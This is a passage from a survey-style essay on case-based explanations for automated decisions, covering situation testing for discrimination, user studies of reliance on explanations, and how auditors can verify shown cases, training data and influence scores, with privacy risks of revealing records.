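The lender's rule doesn't use sex, so it gives a man and a woman with identical records the same decision. It can still produce a difference of 0.50 between the refusal rates of similar women and men. Under the rule, an applicant with two missed payments needs an income of at least 40,000. Suppose the four women and four men similar to Q all missed two payments, three of the women and one of the men earned 39,000, and the rest earned 40,000. The rule refuses three women and one man, although the average incomes of the two groups differ by only 500.

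Something like this happened in Alvarez and Ruggieri's own test. They invented 5,000 loan applicants and a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. With k = 15, situation testing found a positive difference for 55 of the 1,712 women. In those cases, the similar women averaged $224,837 under the bank's formula, just below the cut-off, and the similar men averaged $227,919. Since the bank's rule ignores sex, the test could only have picked up small mismatches in salary and balance.

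Situation testing makes more sense for decisions by people, who can treat identical applicants differently, or by a model that takes sex as an input. It can also check training data before a model learns from them. Such a check would have suited Earnest, the student loan company that Massachusetts accused of training its models on discretionary human decisions.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

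Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turn the idea behind situation testing into a requirement that a decision system must meet for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) lists the probability that the system gives person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. For a loan, D can be the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. If d is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

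Any sharp cut-off breaks this requirement. The lender's rule always approves someone with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 and always refuses someone with two missed payments and an income of 39,000, so D is 1 for two nearly identical people. To comply, the lender would have to decide borderline cases partly by lottery, with the chance of approval rising gradually with the score. Giving everybody the same chance would also comply, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system that meets the requirement with the smallest loss to the lender.

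They don't think equal approval rates for each group are enough for fair treatment. A lender could equalise the rates by approving women who are unlikely to repay instead of more creditworthy ones, perhaps to make women look like bad borrowers.

One objection is that the result depends on who chooses the distance. Dwork and colleagues concede that one of the hardest parts of their proposal is justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, a paper on how to choose comparators, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) borrow a more basic objection from the legal scholar Westen: the principle of treating like people alike is circular, because you have to decide who is alike before you can apply it. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness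 in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights in the distance from data, so the auditor doesn't have to set them by hand. But data can't show which differences should count.

In the Earnest case, one disputed input was the average default rate at an applicant's college. If an auditor matched applicants on that rate, the program would compare each Black applicant with White applicants from colleges with similar rates. The results would then not show any disadvantage that came from the input itself.

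### Counterfactual situation testing

Income, grades and work records can raise the same problem, because earlier discrimination may have shaped them. In an example from *Mutatis Mutandis*, a university denies tenure to Clara and Mike, who have each published 12 papers. Comparing her with Mike doesn't support a claim of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces women's output more than men's. If she would otherwise have published 18 papers, her proper comparator might be Vincent, who published 18 and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri say that an auditor should be able to choose Vincent, though they don't say that choosing Mike is wrong.

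Counterfactual situation testing builds a comparator like Vincent by calculation. It needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how the protected characteristic affects the other features. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried this on survey data about 21,790 US law school applicants. Their equations put the effect of being non-white at −4.64 points on the admission test and −0.22 on the grade average. For a non-white man with a test score of 42 and a grade average of 3.60, the calculation has three steps:

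1. The equations predict 33.16 and 2.99 for a non-white man, so he is 8.84 points and 0.61 above the prediction.
2. Changing his race to white in the equations raises the predictions to 37.80 and 3.21.
3. Adding back what was particular to him gives his white counterpart 46.64 and 3.82.

The rule admits applicants when 0.6 times their grade average plus 0.4 times their test score exceeds 20.8. The applicant gets 18.96 and his counterpart gets 20.95. The program then finds the k non-white applicants most like the applicant and the k white applicants most like the counterpart, and compares the two groups' rejection rates. Plain situation testing would have looked for white applicants with test scores near 42 and grade averages near 3.60, whom the rule also rejects.

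With k = 15, the two methods found positive differences for these numbers of people:

| Data | People tested | Plain situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented loan applicants | women | 55 | 288 |
| Law school applicants | non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Law school applicants | women | 77 | 78 |
| Law school applicants | non-white women, as one group | 14 | 130 |

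The counterfactual version finds extra cases because it uses different comparators. In the loan cases that only this version found, the bank refused 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterparts. Those men earned about $11,000 more.

The counterfactual version doesn't always find more cases. For women applying to law school, it found 43 statistically significant cases, while the plain version found 57. The equations gave sex only a small effect, so the counterparts hardly differed from the women.

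Alvarez and Ruggieri's method counts some people who have nothing to contest. A simpler test, counterfactual fairness, compares each person only with their own counterpart. It found 376 women whom the bank refused but whose counterparts it would have approved. When Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman and her counterpart to the two groups of 15, their method found the same 376 and another 44. The published averages imply that the bank had approved all 44 of those women, whom the method counted because of a disparity among women like them.

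The results for non-white women depend heavily on whether the auditor tests for race and sex separately or treats these women as one group. The program flagged 130 of them as one group, but only 8 when it tested for race and sex separately and required a difference on both. Most of the others did not meet the requirement on sex, because the rule rejected 96% of similar women and 94% of similar men. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises discrimination on several separate grounds but not at their intersection.

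None of these counts is evidence against a real institution. Alvarez and Ruggieri built the loan data to put women at a disadvantage, and they invented the admissions rule, using the typical entry scores of a top law school. Neither rule uses sex or race, so the number of cases depends largely on the effects that the causal model assigns to sex and race. Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that in a setting already known to be biased, the test can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They also assume that no unrecorded factor affects several of the variables at once, which is hard to check, and they expect the people involved to agree on the causal model. A lender and an applicant in a dispute may well disagree about the model, but they could then argue about a specific claim, such as whether race accounts for all 4.64 points.

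### Newer tests and current practice

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, needs neither a distance measure nor a causal model, because the method changes the applicant's data instead of looking for similar applicants. It replaces a candidate's protected characteristics, and any inputs listed as close proxies for them, with those of the favoured group, and then scores the candidate again. On census data, checking the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55% of the people who had been harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions by group. This comparison favours the method, because Barach defines harm by the same rescoring. The method also misses any proxy that isn't listed. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but didn't bring it within the usual US legal limit, because inputs that Barach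 treated as merit were still correlated with protected characteristics.

Auditors of language models can invent both members of a pair. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) presents models with two candidates who have identical credentials and different demographics, so any difference in outcome must come from the demographics or the order of the candidates. Invented candidates have no unrecorded savings or references that could explain a difference, but they can't show what happened to a real applicant.

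US lenders mostly compare whole groups. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in fair lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Firms that tested for disparate impact used measures such as the ratio of approval rates, but there was no agreed method or threshold. Lenders are wary of collecting data on race, and many estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates may partly cancel out over thousands of applicants, but a single error could put someone in the wrong group of four. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact from its main fair lending regulation, though Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact.

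Matched cases may become harder to find. *Private Again* (2026) argues that when AI agents deal with businesses for customers, the records will contain only agents, so a customer who suspects discrimination won't be able to identify a similar person outside her group. This is more likely to affect shops than banks, because lenders need to know who their borrowers are.

### From a disparity to a finding of discrimination

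Alvarez and Ruggieri call the result of such a test *prima facie* evidence, which is enough to require an answer from the lender but doesn't settle the case. Suppose loan officers make the decisions, and the auditor finds a difference of 0.50 in refusal rates between 12 women and 12 men. This shows that, among applicants with similar recorded incomes and missed payments, the officers refused women more often. The lender might reply that the men had savings, which the officers saw but did not record.

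Gaps in the records can also hide discrimination. If officers recorded women's late payments as missed but not men's, a woman with two recorded missed payments would be a better risk than a man with two. A lender that refused both groups at the same rate would then be treating women worse.

Even with complete records, the auditor couldn't tell from the difference alone what caused it. Perhaps most of the women applied at a branch with a stricter manager. The auditor could check by comparing women and men within each branch, but might again have only four of each.

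## How people read comparison cases

Comparison cases are useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from them, but researchers have rarely tested whether they do. Dodge points out that Keane and Kenny surveyed 1,102 papers and found fewer than five with adequate user tests. Results from existing experiments conflict, partly because some measured how people rated an explanation and others measured whether it improved their decisions.

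### Fairness ratings

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, among other things. They wrote explanations in four styles, which would look something like this for Q:

| Style | Explanation for Q |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Income counted +3 and missed payments −4. |
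| Sensitivity | With one missed payment, you would have got the loan. |
| Demographic | Of past borrowers with two missed payments, 0% repaid. |
| Case-based | A similar past borrower, C, earned 16,000, missed two payments and defaulted. |

In one online experiment, 325 participants each saw 12 decisions. Each participant saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanations. They rated whether the process was fair, whether the computer had considered appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation mostly made no significant difference to their ratings.

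Another 65 participants saw all four styles for the same person, who had supposedly applied to four lenders or insurers. The case-based style did worst in this group. Participants consistently rated it below the sensitivity style on whether the decision was fair and used appropriate factors and, in the loan cases, on whether the person deserved the refusal. So the finding that people dislike case-based explanations comes mainly from side-by-side comparisons. An applicant who receives a single refusal letter is more like the 325 participants who saw only one style.

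Interviews with 19 other people suggest some reasons for the low ratings. Two participants made reasonable complaints about explanations that describe one person. One objected that an employee's poor performance after a promotion doesn't mean a similar employee would also perform badly, because other things could have affected the first employee's performance. The other wanted to know how many past customers the computer had considered.

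Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, without a real model. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) generated the same four styles of explanation from a real model, trained on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The model was right about two-thirds of the time. Each of 160 online workers then rated the fairness of six predictions. The case-based explanations usually cited identical people in the training data, and they contradicted the model's prediction in 16% of test cases.

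Participants rated case-based explanations as slightly less fair than the input influence and demographic styles. The differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they appeared only after the researchers controlled for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race.

However, a low fairness rating can be the right response. In two of the six cases each participant saw, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. Participants rated these cases less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with the case-based and sensitivity styles than with the two styles that describe the model or data in general. A firm that chose the explanation style people rated fairest could therefore end up with one that makes unfair decisions harder to notice.

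The case-based style did not show that race had made the difference, because race was one of the features that everyone in the comparison shared. It could show that support for the prediction was weak. The affected defendants were all close to the decision boundary, where the model's confidence averaged 52%. One participant complained that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The sensitivity style stated that a different race would have changed the prediction. This lowered ratings only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants considered it fair or were neutral.

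### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Evaluating XAI*, using a system that advises people with diabetes on managing their condition. They compared explanations that gave a rule or an example with no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both rules and examples persuaded people to follow its advice even when it was incorrect, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues attribute this to both styles giving details of a single decision without the underlying reasons.

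This is a problem for methods that choose cases because they are convincing, such as Cummins and Bridge's. A case that convinces people of a correct prediction may also convince them of an incorrect one.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, got a much better result from examples. Half of their 26 participants used census records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half used online biographies to judge which of five professions someone had. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI model's prediction. For eight of the cases, they also saw how much each feature had counted toward the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

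| Who decided | Income: correct | Profession: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants with the model and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with the model and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Seeing feature weights or similar cases helped participants when the model was right. When it was wrong, participants who saw feature weights did worse than they had done alone, while those who saw similar cases did about as well as they had alone.

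The reason seems to be that the similar cases exposed the model's mistakes. If the model had also been wrong about both of the similar cases, participants usually rejected its prediction. The published counts for the two tasks, added together, show how strong the effect was when the model's prediction was wrong:

| The model's record on the two similar cases | Wrong predictions shown | Participant still gave the right answer |
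|---|---|---|
| Wrong about both | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| Wrong about one | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Right about both | 33 | 9 (27%) |

The model being wrong about both similar cases was also a reliable warning, since this never happened in the 130 judgments where its prediction was correct. But the warning was missing for most of the wrong predictions, and without it participants accepted most of the model's mistakes.

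The experiment was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. Participants judged each case on their own before they saw the model's prediction, so some of the improvement over their first answers may come from taking a second look, though this would not explain the difference between the two kinds of explanation. The model was wrong in 6 of the 16 cases because the researchers deliberately included extra errors, and doubting a model helps less when it is usually right.

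### Showing an opposing case

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023) tested whether readers become more careful when they also see a similar case with the opposite outcome. They used a system that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each of the 89 participants saw 12 predictions. The explanation was the most similar past drinker alone, that drinker with a table or a written summary of similarities and differences, or that drinker plus the most similar one with the opposite outcome (the nearest unlike neighbour).

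Adding the nearest unlike neighbour lowered the ratings. Participants found this explanation less informative and less convincing than the version with a table, and trusted the system less, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other three versions did not differ significantly from one another. Average ratings were above the midpoint for all four versions, so these participants did not dislike case-based explanations in general.

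About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and participants did not know which, so lower trust in it may well be an improvement, even though Gates and colleagues describe the opposing case as detrimental. The experiment can't show whether the opposing case helped people spot errors, because the researchers collected ratings and did not ask participants to decide who was over the limit. Gates and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, which found that opposing cases made little difference overall but were useful when people thought the system's recommendation was wrong.

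Opposing cases are not enough on their own, though. Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Wang and Yin always showed participants one example from the predicted class and one from a different class. They found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature-based explanations did. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model classified correctly, so participants never saw it make a mistake.

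Suppose the lender once made exceptions for two people who earned 31,000 and had missed two payments, and both repaid. The rule gives each of them −0.9 and would have refused them. If the lender showed a loan officer these two cases, with the rule's decision and the outcome for each, the officer would have good reason to question Q's refusal. Showing A as an opposing case would not give the officer that reason, because the rule gets A right.

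### Other reasons why the results differ

How people use comparison cases probably depends on the kind of data. In the biography task, participants sometimes learned from the examples what to look for. One correctly rejected the model's answer of "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as two similar biographies, both by professors. This happened less often with the census records. With images, people can often see that two examples don't match. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who saw typical examples of each class accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw feature-based explanations. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the images were, which may have made them look more carefully.

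Leake argued that the ratings were poor because some outcomes, such as car accidents, are too unpredictable for similar cases to be convincing. That fits the complaints in Binns and colleagues' interviews, but it doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' results. Anyone who copied the true answer from the nearest case would have been right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on professions. Participants did better by also considering how the cases differed and whether the model had made mistakes.

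Another possible reason is that the cases in the unfavourable studies were not faithful. Su and colleagues want an explanation to show all the cases that support a prediction, and a defender of case-based explanation can use that standard to dismiss much of the evidence about fairness. Binns and colleagues had no model, and Dodge and colleagues used logistic regression, which does not look up past cases. Participants who complained that one similar person was a poor reason for a decision were right, because no real decision had been made that way.

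This reply has some merit, since the system that Gates and colleagues tested did decide by comparing cases and got favourable ratings. But the largest improvement in decisions came from cases that were not faithful either. Chen and colleagues' model was a random forest, and they found the similar cases afterwards with an ordinary distance measure. Those cases helped by showing where the model tended to go wrong, which they could do even though the model hadn't used them. None of these experiments compared faithful and unfaithful cases while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of faithfulness on readers is unknown.

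Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help readers understand what the model does, but cannot help them understand when it is wrong unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Feature weights are an explanation of this kind, whereas a past case with its true outcome adds a fact about the world that even a reader with little knowledge can check the model against.

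### How to measure reliance

The explanation people prefer is not always the one that helps them most. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 11 participants preferred feature weights, 10 preferred similar cases and 5 had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred feature weights, 7 made better decisions with similar cases. Adhikari (2018) found a similar difference between measures in a master's thesis, *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models*. Examples did significantly better than feature importance, and better than no explanation, on transparency and users' confidence, but made no significant difference to whether users accepted the system.

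Accuracy can also hide whether people rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose two loan officers each review ten of the system's refusals, two of which are mistakes. One officer upholds all ten. The other overturns both mistakes but also two correct refusals. Both officers get eight out of ten right, although the first relied on the system too much and the second too little. To detect the difference, a researcher has to count wrongly upheld refusals separately from wrongly overturned ones.

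Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They started from 729 search results and excluded, among others, studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. They found three different views of what appropriate reliance means among the 22 studies, which makes the results hard to compare. Methods for improving reliance, including explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

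Studies also differ in when participants see the advice. In most of the 22 studies, people made their own decision first and could then change it. This lets researchers see whose minds the advice changed, but Chen and colleagues point out that people who have just committed to an answer may be less inclined to follow the AI. A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation as soon as the file opens might rely on it more.

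### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with AI models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated five earlier human studies with 14 models that can process both text and images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They checked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, and did not expect the scores themselves to match. The average rank correlation over all models and studies was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

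Chen and colleagues' experiment was one of the five. On the income task, all 14 models had a positive correlation with the human results. Four matched the human order exactly, and nine had a correlation of exactly 0.5. This is limited evidence of agreement because there were only three conditions: no AI advice, advice with feature weights and advice with similar cases. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and half of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.5.

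A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because a model can get it whether or not it reproduces the most important result, that similar cases helped most. Human participants did half a percentage point better working alone than with feature weights, a difference well within chance. A model that reversed only those two conditions would score 0.5 and still reproduce the important result. A model that ranked working alone first and similar cases second would also score 0.5, but it would get that result wrong.

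In the biography task, the models identified professions so well that advice could hardly improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main analysis. A more basic limitation is that testing a simulated participant that can already answer correctly doesn't show whether an explanation would mislead a person who doesn't know the answer.

Agreement was highest, averaging 0.76, for a study of how explanations affect people's interest in watching a recommended film. This suggests that models may be better at predicting what people find persuasive than what helps them decide correctly, though the film study also had more conditions to rank. None of the five studies concerned fairness. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to choose which explanations to test on people, and do not propose replacing the human tests.

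### From lay readers to auditors

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and none of the experiments described above set out to test auditors. Auditors have more time than these participants, can ask for more cases, and usually want to judge a system instead of a single prediction. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe an auditor's main goal as finding out whether the model's decisions and errors comply with the law. Someone with that goal might welcome the opposing cases that lowered trust in the pub experiment. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts in more complex fields might make better use of them.

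Some evidence suggests that experience makes people more independent of an algorithm. Chen and colleagues cite research on child welfare in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones tended to investigate further on their own. Among the volunteers who rated Nematov's explanations, those who knew more about machine learning were more likely to say that the examples helped them understand a wrong prediction.

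Technical training alone doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. Nearly three-quarters of Chen and colleagues' participants used machine learning often or considered themselves experts in it, but feature weights still led them to accept wrong predictions. They were not experts in salaries or biographies, and an auditor who understands statistics but knows little about lending could be in a similar position.

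The most useful result for auditors is that readers caught errors when they could compare the model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases. An auditor can ask for both the predictions and the outcomes, but a lender may not have the outcomes. It usually learns whether people repaid only if it gave them a loan, so wrongly refused applicants rarely appear in its records as mistakes.

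## Whether an auditor can rely on the cases shown

Suppose the lender's letter to Q lists C, D and A with their outcomes and calls them the three most similar past borrowers. To check that claim, an auditor needs the training records, the distance formula and permission to rerun the search. If the search compares embeddings, the auditor also needs the network that computes them, since a list of embeddings could have come from any network. If the lender chose the cases by influence, the auditor also needs the training code and settings, and for some methods the saved checkpoints.

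### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as embeddings, and white-box access includes all the parameters. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's information about how the system is built and used, including the training data, code and internal test results.

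White-box access doesn't include the training data. An auditor could read every parameter of the lender's model and still not know whether C exists. For the letter to Q, the possibilities are roughly these:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | whether the listed cases support the refusal | whether C, D and A are real |
| Queries to the model | how the model would decide for C, D, A or anyone else | whether C, D and A are real |
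| The training records | whether the cases are real and their outcomes correct, and whether any closer cases are missing | whether the choice of cases depends on the model |
| Records, model, search program and training code | whether the search gives the same three people, and what happens without C | whether these are the files the lender really used |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system behaves. Such access is useful for testing a rule or a counterfactual, but much less useful for checking comparison cases. The auditor can submit C's details and learn that the model would refuse C, but this doesn't show that C is a real person, because the model would also refuse an invented person with the same details.

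Developers often resist giving more access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors, and remote interfaces that run an auditor's tests without letting the auditor copy the model. In one version of remote access, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real ones. An auditor could check the lender's search this way, but would have to trust the lender to run the test on the right file.

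### What an applicant can check from outside

Q has only a decision and a letter. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares someone in this position to a person turned away from a nightclub with an excuse. It proves that a single explanation from a remote system can't show that the system doesn't discriminate, because there is always a lawful rule that would have produced the same decision. A provider can therefore give a misleading explanation that fits everything the applicant knows. Le Merrer and Trédan expect this to be easier with examples than with the strict logical explanations in their proof.

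More queries help an auditor expose a false explanation. If a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes, then admits someone else in white shoes, his stated reason was false. For a model, the equivalent evidence is a pair of applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic and get different decisions. A model that discriminates always has at least one such pair, but the auditor may have to try every possible input to find it.

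Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and replaced four sensitive features of each test applicant with those of another real applicant. Changing all four reversed 4.25% of decisions. Changing only sex and marital status reversed 0.27%. If p is the share of pairs that reveal the problem, the chance of missing it in n tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To reduce that chance to 1%, a tester would need about 106 pairs when changing all four features and about 1,700 when changing only sex and marital status. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 for a 1% risk, but those figures correspond to a risk of 0.1%. No ordinary applicant could submit even 106 pairs of applications, and a provider can limit the number of queries.

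Applicants could pool their letters instead, though two real people rarely match on every legitimate feature. Pooling comparison cases can also show whether a letter left out a closer case. Suppose someone else's letter mentions H, who earned 28,000, missed two payments and repaid. H is at a distance of 0.2 from Q, much closer than C at 1.4, so H should have been on Q's list if the lender already had H's record. But if the lender leaves H out of every letter, pooling won't reveal the omission.

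### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Genuine, correctly chosen cases may still fail to show what is wrong with a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in training sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every image of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images the model had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class. A model counted as normal only if the figure was below 10%.

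The study compared three kinds of explanation. Four feature attribution methods highlighted the pixels that mattered to a prediction. A concept method called TCAV measured how much a prediction depended on concepts the user had named in advance. The third kind used Koh and Liang's method to rank training images by their influence on a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, attribution usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the attributions' similarity to an ideal explanation was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But for normal models that ignored the tag, similarity to the same ideal was still 0.46 to 0.61. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur.

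The influence ranking was similarly limited. For a test image with the tag, it placed more tagged training images near the top if the model relied on the tag. For ordinary test images, a statistical test could not distinguish that model's rankings from a normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues add that the shortcut can improve a model's result on the identical class test, which checks whether the top-ranked examples belong to the right class. Because all the tagged images belong to one class, a defective model's explanations can look better than a sound model's.

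They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
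| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the defective model, and only when given a warning. People who saw influential training images gave the same median answer every time, so the images seem to have made them more doubtful about models in general without helping them tell bad models from good ones.

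*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown shortcuts. Even so, an auditor shouldn't rely on the cases shown for a few typical decisions. It would be better to ask for explanations of cases from every hospital, branch or scanner, and to search the training data directly for anything that correlates with the labels. In Adebayo and colleagues' data, a simple count would have shown that every tagged X-ray had the same label, if someone had recorded the tags.

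### Proving which data the model learned from

An auditor with full access still has to trust that the lender handed over the right file. The auditor can retrain a small model and compare the parameters, but a match doesn't prove that the file is right. If the lender had left F out, retraining would give a penalty of 2.027 instead of 2, and the auditor would notice. If the file instead showed C earning 17,000 and D earning 14,000, the penalty would still be exactly 2.

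A commitment makes it harder to substitute another file later. The lender computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes completely if a single digit of the record changes. It then combines the hashes into one code and publishes it. If C's record comes up in a dispute, anyone can check it against the published code. A match shows that C's record was in the file when the lender published the code, but not that the lender trained its model on the file or that C defaulted.

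Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to connect the data to the model. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the saved checkpoints. The developer must also calculate the random seed from hashes of the data. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so changing one record changes the whole order. The auditor then looks for signs that the model trained on the stated examples at the stated time, using

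memorisation of example d = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

This number usually jumps just after the model trains on d. If it doesn't, the auditor can retrain that part of the run and see whether doing so produces the next checkpoint.

Checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, these checks detected several known ways of faking a training record. They would miss a modest amount of undisclosed data added in a few places, so they can't rule out training on a small set of copyrighted texts. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their method is provably secure. The auditor also needs to see the confidential data.

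Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that last problem by letting a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to the data and the model's parameters and proves that training on the data produced those parameters. The auditor can then choose any function of the data and parameters, and the developer returns the result with a proof. For Q, the function could be "find the three records closest to Q, counting missed payments double". The auditor would learn that C, D and A were the correct answer without seeing B, E or F.

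Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that an audit can cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Checking each proof takes about 10 milliseconds. The method reveals the model's general design and does not protect against bad data. If a clerk wrongly recorded C's default, the lender could still prove that C was one of the three nearest defaulters and repayers in its file.

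A lender may not need anything more elaborate. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes proofs that a model was built from a committed data set using XGBoost, a decision tree method widely used on tables such as loan files. *ExpProof* (2025) describes similar proofs for explanations, which show that a local surrogate was the correct output of a version of LIME on a committed model.

Proofs of training are still very slow to produce for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model. In *zkLLMPoT*, they instead prove how well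 a committed model does on tests that the auditor chooses afterwards, which doesn't show where the model learned its answers. Xia and colleagues also describe trusted hardware, which is much faster but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

An auditor has to check influence scores separately. Recomputing them can take a great deal of computation. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) note in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* that three million networks were trained for the original datamodels work. An auditor could apply the standard test of retraining on random subsets, but a large error might mean that the scores are wrong or that no set of scores would do better. The paper's protocol estimates how far the scores are from the best possible ones. The number of models the auditor has to train doesn't depend on the size of the data set, but grows in proportion to 1/ε²,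 where ε is the extra squared error the auditor will tolerate.

If ε is 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000, which is easy for the lending formula but infeasible for a large language model. The guarantee also applies only to the scores as a whole. If each record has a one-half chance of being in each subset, an error of 0.1 in C's score adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The auditor could therefore accept the full list of scores even though the one that matters most to Q is wrong.

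### What the shown records reveal

C may object, because Q learns from the letter that someone with an income of 16,000 missed two payments and defaulted, which might be enough to identify C in a small town. Someone who already knows C's income and payment record could also submit them as a new application. A similarity search would then return C's record at a distance of zero, confirming that C had borrowed from this lender and showing what happened to the loan.

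Influence-based explanations reveal fewer people this way, but still many. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) submitted each training example to simple classifiers and checked whether it was among the most influential examples for its own prediction.

| Training data | Appeared in the top 1 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |
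| Hospital records | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Dog and fish photos | 16% | 24% | 28% |

Unusual people were often more exposed, because unusual examples tend to have more influence. With ten examples per explanation, explanations of the hospital model revealed 95% of Asian American patients and 74% of Caucasian patients. With five, they revealed every child under ten, though each training set of 2,000 included only about four. The pattern had exceptions, such as the census data, where the explanations revealed 19% of Black people and 28% of White people.

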